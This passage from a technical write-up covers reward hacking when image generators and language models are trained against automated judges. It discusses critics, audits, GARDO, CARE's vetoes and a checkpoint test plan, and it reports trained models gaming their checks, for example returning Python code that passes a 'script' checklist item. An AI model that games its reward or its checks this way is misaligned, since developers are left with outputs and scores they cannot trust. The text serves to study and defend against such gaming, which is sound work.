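| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

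The audits clearly improved the final result, while the projection only sped up learning. With full auditing, the projected version reached 85% correct after five rounds, compared with 66% without projection. The simpler version works much like a negative reward for each false pass an auditor finds, so it would be fairly easy to add to a gate.

Auditing a quarter of the passing answers took an average of 72 labels per run. In image training with batches of 1,152 images, the size used in Arena's training, it would take up to 288 labels at every step. People couldn't keep up with that, so a slower and more accurate model would have to do most of the auditing. The labels in the experiment were also always right, but real auditors make mistakes.

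Audits that affect training are also part of the reward, so the model can learn to exploit an auditor's blind spots just as it exploits a critic's. Testing the gate therefore requires a second set of audits that never affects training.

### Adversarial noise and shared weaknesses

Adversarial noise is difficult for a gate to catch because the critic, like the judge, is usually a neural network that such noise can fool. The gate helps only if the critic can detect the noise and doesn't share the weakness that made the judge score it too highly. If the judge and critic are built on the same image network, one noise pattern might both raise the judge's score and keep the critic from flagging the image. A critic that shrinks the image before processing it may also remove fine noise that still affects the judge's score.

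*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* gives some evidence that other networks can catch these failures, although it involved no reinforcement learning. An image generator was set to draw one kind of object while a judge's gradient steered it towards a prompt for another. This worked when the objects were similar. When the steering was from a panda to a lion, a classifier not used in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. When the objects were less similar, the judge's score stayed about as high as for a normal image, but two such classifiers gave the requested object a probability of only about 0.14. The preference network ImageReward also scored these images lower, at −0.71 compared with +0.30 for normal ones.

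The study warns that all its checks come from networks with related pretraining, so they may miss the same things. Adding a classifier's score to the judge's kept more images recognisable but lowered the judge's score, a result the study describes as a trade-off rather than a fix.

Before relying on a critic, a developer can test whether it shares the judge's weaknesses. The test is to run the critic on images from the ungated pilot run that fooled the judge but that people reject. If the critic passes most of them, the gate won't stop the model from making more.

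### Making the judge harder to exploit

Another approach is to change the score that training follows. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly raises its score. Their method replaces the judge's score $r(x)$ with the lowest score found among very similar images:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

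Here $\delta$ is a small change to the image and $\rho$ is its maximum size. The approximation takes a single step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. This step lowers the score much more for an image whose high score depends on a delicate pattern than for one that the judge rates highly for more robust reasons. The program also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights before it produces the image. Neither change requires retraining the judge.

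In one run with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and Sim tracked how steeply the judge's score fell after such changes. When the fall was steeper, scores from two other judges tended to be lower, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits their explanation, but the steepness and the scores could both have drifted during the run for other reasons.

The method's benefits varied widely. They were largest with AlignProp, which trains the generator by following the judge's gradient. On one set of test prompts, AlignProp alone lowered the starting model's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding the new method raised PickScore to 21.53, and the training judge's score also rose more than with AlignProp alone. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore hardly changed.

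Seventeen people compared images from the larger models with and without the method. They preferred the images made with the method in 57% to 65% of comparisons on visual quality, and 57% to 68% on how well the images matched the prompt. Kim and Sim say this study is too small to be conclusive.

Their experiments used training methods that follow the judge's gradient, which GRPO does not do. They suggest extending the idea to methods that use only scores, but leave this for later work. A simple version would score several slightly altered copies of each image and keep the lowest score. This should help most with adversarial noise. It would help little with a street scene filled by one large sign, because the lettering stays just as readable when the image is slightly altered.

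### GARDO's selective penalty

The "gate" in GARDO, the method from He and colleagues, only selects images for the KL penalty. To select them, the program compares the training judge $R$ with two others, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$U(x) = w(R(x)) - \frac{w(R_1(x)) + w(R_2(x))}{2}$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given judge's score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% on the other two judges has $U = 0.65$. At first the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest values, and the program adjusts this share during training.

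GARDO also resets the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy whenever the two have moved too far apart, or after 100 updates. Finally, it multiplies each positive advantage by how much the image differs from the most similar one in its group, which favours variety among good images.

He and colleagues compared GARDO with GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on text rendering for 600 steps and on GenEval for 2,000. In the table, HPSv3 is a preference network that is not used in GARDO's training. The version with a KL penalty on every image also skips the division by the group's standard deviation.

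| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached almost the same target scores as unpenalised GRPO and avoided most of the loss in quality, though its HPSv3 score in the GenEval run was still below the starting model's. Part of the benefit came from the diversity term, without which the HPSv3 score was 8.61. In addition, He and colleagues report gains on two measures they call "unseen", the Aesthetic score and ImageReward, but GARDO uses both to decide where the penalty applies.

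When He and colleagues extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 slowly fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. Replacing the reference model may contribute to these declines. Each replacement lets the policy move away from a new starting point, so the penalty no longer limits its total distance from the original model. In the worked example, five full rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, each starting from the previous result, would lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.02$. Real GARDO runs are more complicated because most images receive no penalty and training may not reach the best policy between replacements.

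GARDO and a gate could work together. GARDO doesn't need a list of defects, so it can restrain exploits that nobody has identified, as long as the other judges don't also overrate them. A gate can remove credit for known defects.

### Adding vetoes during training

CARE updates its checks as the language model being trained learns new ways around them. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good reference answer for each prompt. At every step, a second language model compares the highest-scoring new answer with the reference. If the new answer satisfies a checklist item only superficially, the second model rewrites the item or adds a veto. Otherwise, it looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns that into a new or stricter checklist item.

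In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the model returned Python code. The checklist required only "a script", so the code passed. CARE added a veto requiring a broadcast script rather than a program.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps and had a separate model compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed checklist, the trained model's win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300. Averaged over three runs, it was 24% at step 100, 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300. The win rate also rose throughout training in comparisons with Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a model that CARE didn't use.

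The full method combines vetoes with stricter quality criteria, so the vetoes alone don't explain its results. Vetoes and rewritten items alone gave a fairly stable win rate that ended 23 points below the full method's. With only the stricter quality criteria, the win rate rose quickly and then declined after about step 200. The vetoes probably helped prevent that decline, although Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs of these partial versions.

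They also tested whether the new rules had to act as vetoes. On InfoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, the version with vetoes scored 82.9. When the same kind of rule was an ordinary checklist item, which an answer's other strengths could outweigh, the score was 80.8. Removing the reference answers lowered the score more, to 77.4.

A likely reason is that the program often misidentified exploits when it had no reference. Two stronger language models both agreed with 95% of its decisions with a reference, but only 65% without one. These errors matter because a veto enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Image training could similarly compare each output with a sound reference image for its prompt, but a good picture can differ from the reference in many more ways.

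New rules also take effect slowly, because each veto applies to one prompt and the program returns to that prompt only after about 94 steps. In a 300-step run, a veto can therefore affect training only two or three times. The comparisons make each step take 41% longer.

### When each new critic becomes a target

One objection to adding critics is that each one gives the model something new to exploit. To see how far this objection holds, suppose the developer in the worked example adds a critic that catches nine-tenths of the previously undetected defects, leaving undetected defects in only 0.05% of the starting model's images.

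| Undetected defects | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.02$ | 99% | 92% |

The new critic is very useful under a strong KL penalty but becomes nearly useless as the penalty weakens. It divides the starting share of undetected defects by ten, but weakening the penalty multiplies their weight exponentially. Adding critics therefore works best alongside some limit on how far the model moves. More critics also cause more false blocks.

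### A test plan

A developer should write the test plan before training starts and run it at regular checkpoints. The plan below combines methods from several of these studies, but none of them tested the whole plan. The plan needs a fixed set of test prompts that never appear in training, and an ungated run trained for the same number of steps. Without the ungated run, the developer can't tell how much of any change is due to the gate.

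**Judges kept out of training.** At least two judges should score every checkpoint without affecting the reward, the critics or the KL penalty. They should have different pretraining from the training judge and preferably measure something different. The developer should first check that they can detect known defects, because three general preference networks missed the distorted bodies in the earlier PickScore run.

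People should compare images made from the same prompt by the gated, ungated and starting models, two at a time, in random order and without knowing which model made which. With 400 comparisons between two models, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 100 it is about 10, too wide to detect many of the differences in these studies.

**Audits of passing outputs.** People should also check a random sample of passing images for defects. If they find none in 300 images, the true share of passing images with defects is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. In the worked example, they would find one or two false passes in a sample of 300 at the start and about 12 at $\beta = 0.1$. Checking for unsafe content requires a larger sample, because showing that its share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no failures.

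Auditors should examine the highest-scoring passing images as a separate sample. Training reinforces these images most strongly, so new exploits will probably appear there first, but this sample can't be used to estimate the overall defect rate. Auditors can also overlook artifacts, as the new annotators in the Structured Defect Grounding study did, and this can easily make a gate look better than it is. Mixing in some images with known defects helps show how many the auditors miss.

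To measure diversity, the program can convert images from the same prompt into feature vectors and average the distances between them, as GARDO does. It should include only images that pass the gate, since broken ones can make a model look more varied. Reviewing a sample of rejected images can show whether the critic is wrongly blocking a whole style, such as watercolour.

The developer should plot the pass rate over time for each critic and each type of prompt. A falling rate may mean that the model is losing its learning signal. The rate can rise either because the model is learning to make sound images or because it is learning to make defects that the critic misses, and the audits can distinguish the two.

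**Stopping rules.** Training should pause if any of these happens:

- An audit finds clearly more defects among passing images than the audit of the starting model did.
- The training judge's score rises while a judge kept out of training gives lower scores at two checkpoints in a row.
- People prefer images from an earlier checkpoint by more than the margin of error.
- Diversity falls below a limit chosen in advance.
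- For unsafe content, an audit finds even one serious failure.

After a pause, the developer should find out what went wrong, repair or add a critic, and restart from the last checkpoint that met every condition. Continuing from the current model is riskier because bad behaviour can persist, as it did in the earlier Lagrangian runs.

Repeated testing also introduces bias. If a developer checks twenty checkpoints and keeps the one with the best results, some of that checkpoint's advantage will be due to luck. The final model therefore needs one more round of human comparisons and audits, on prompts that were not used to choose it.
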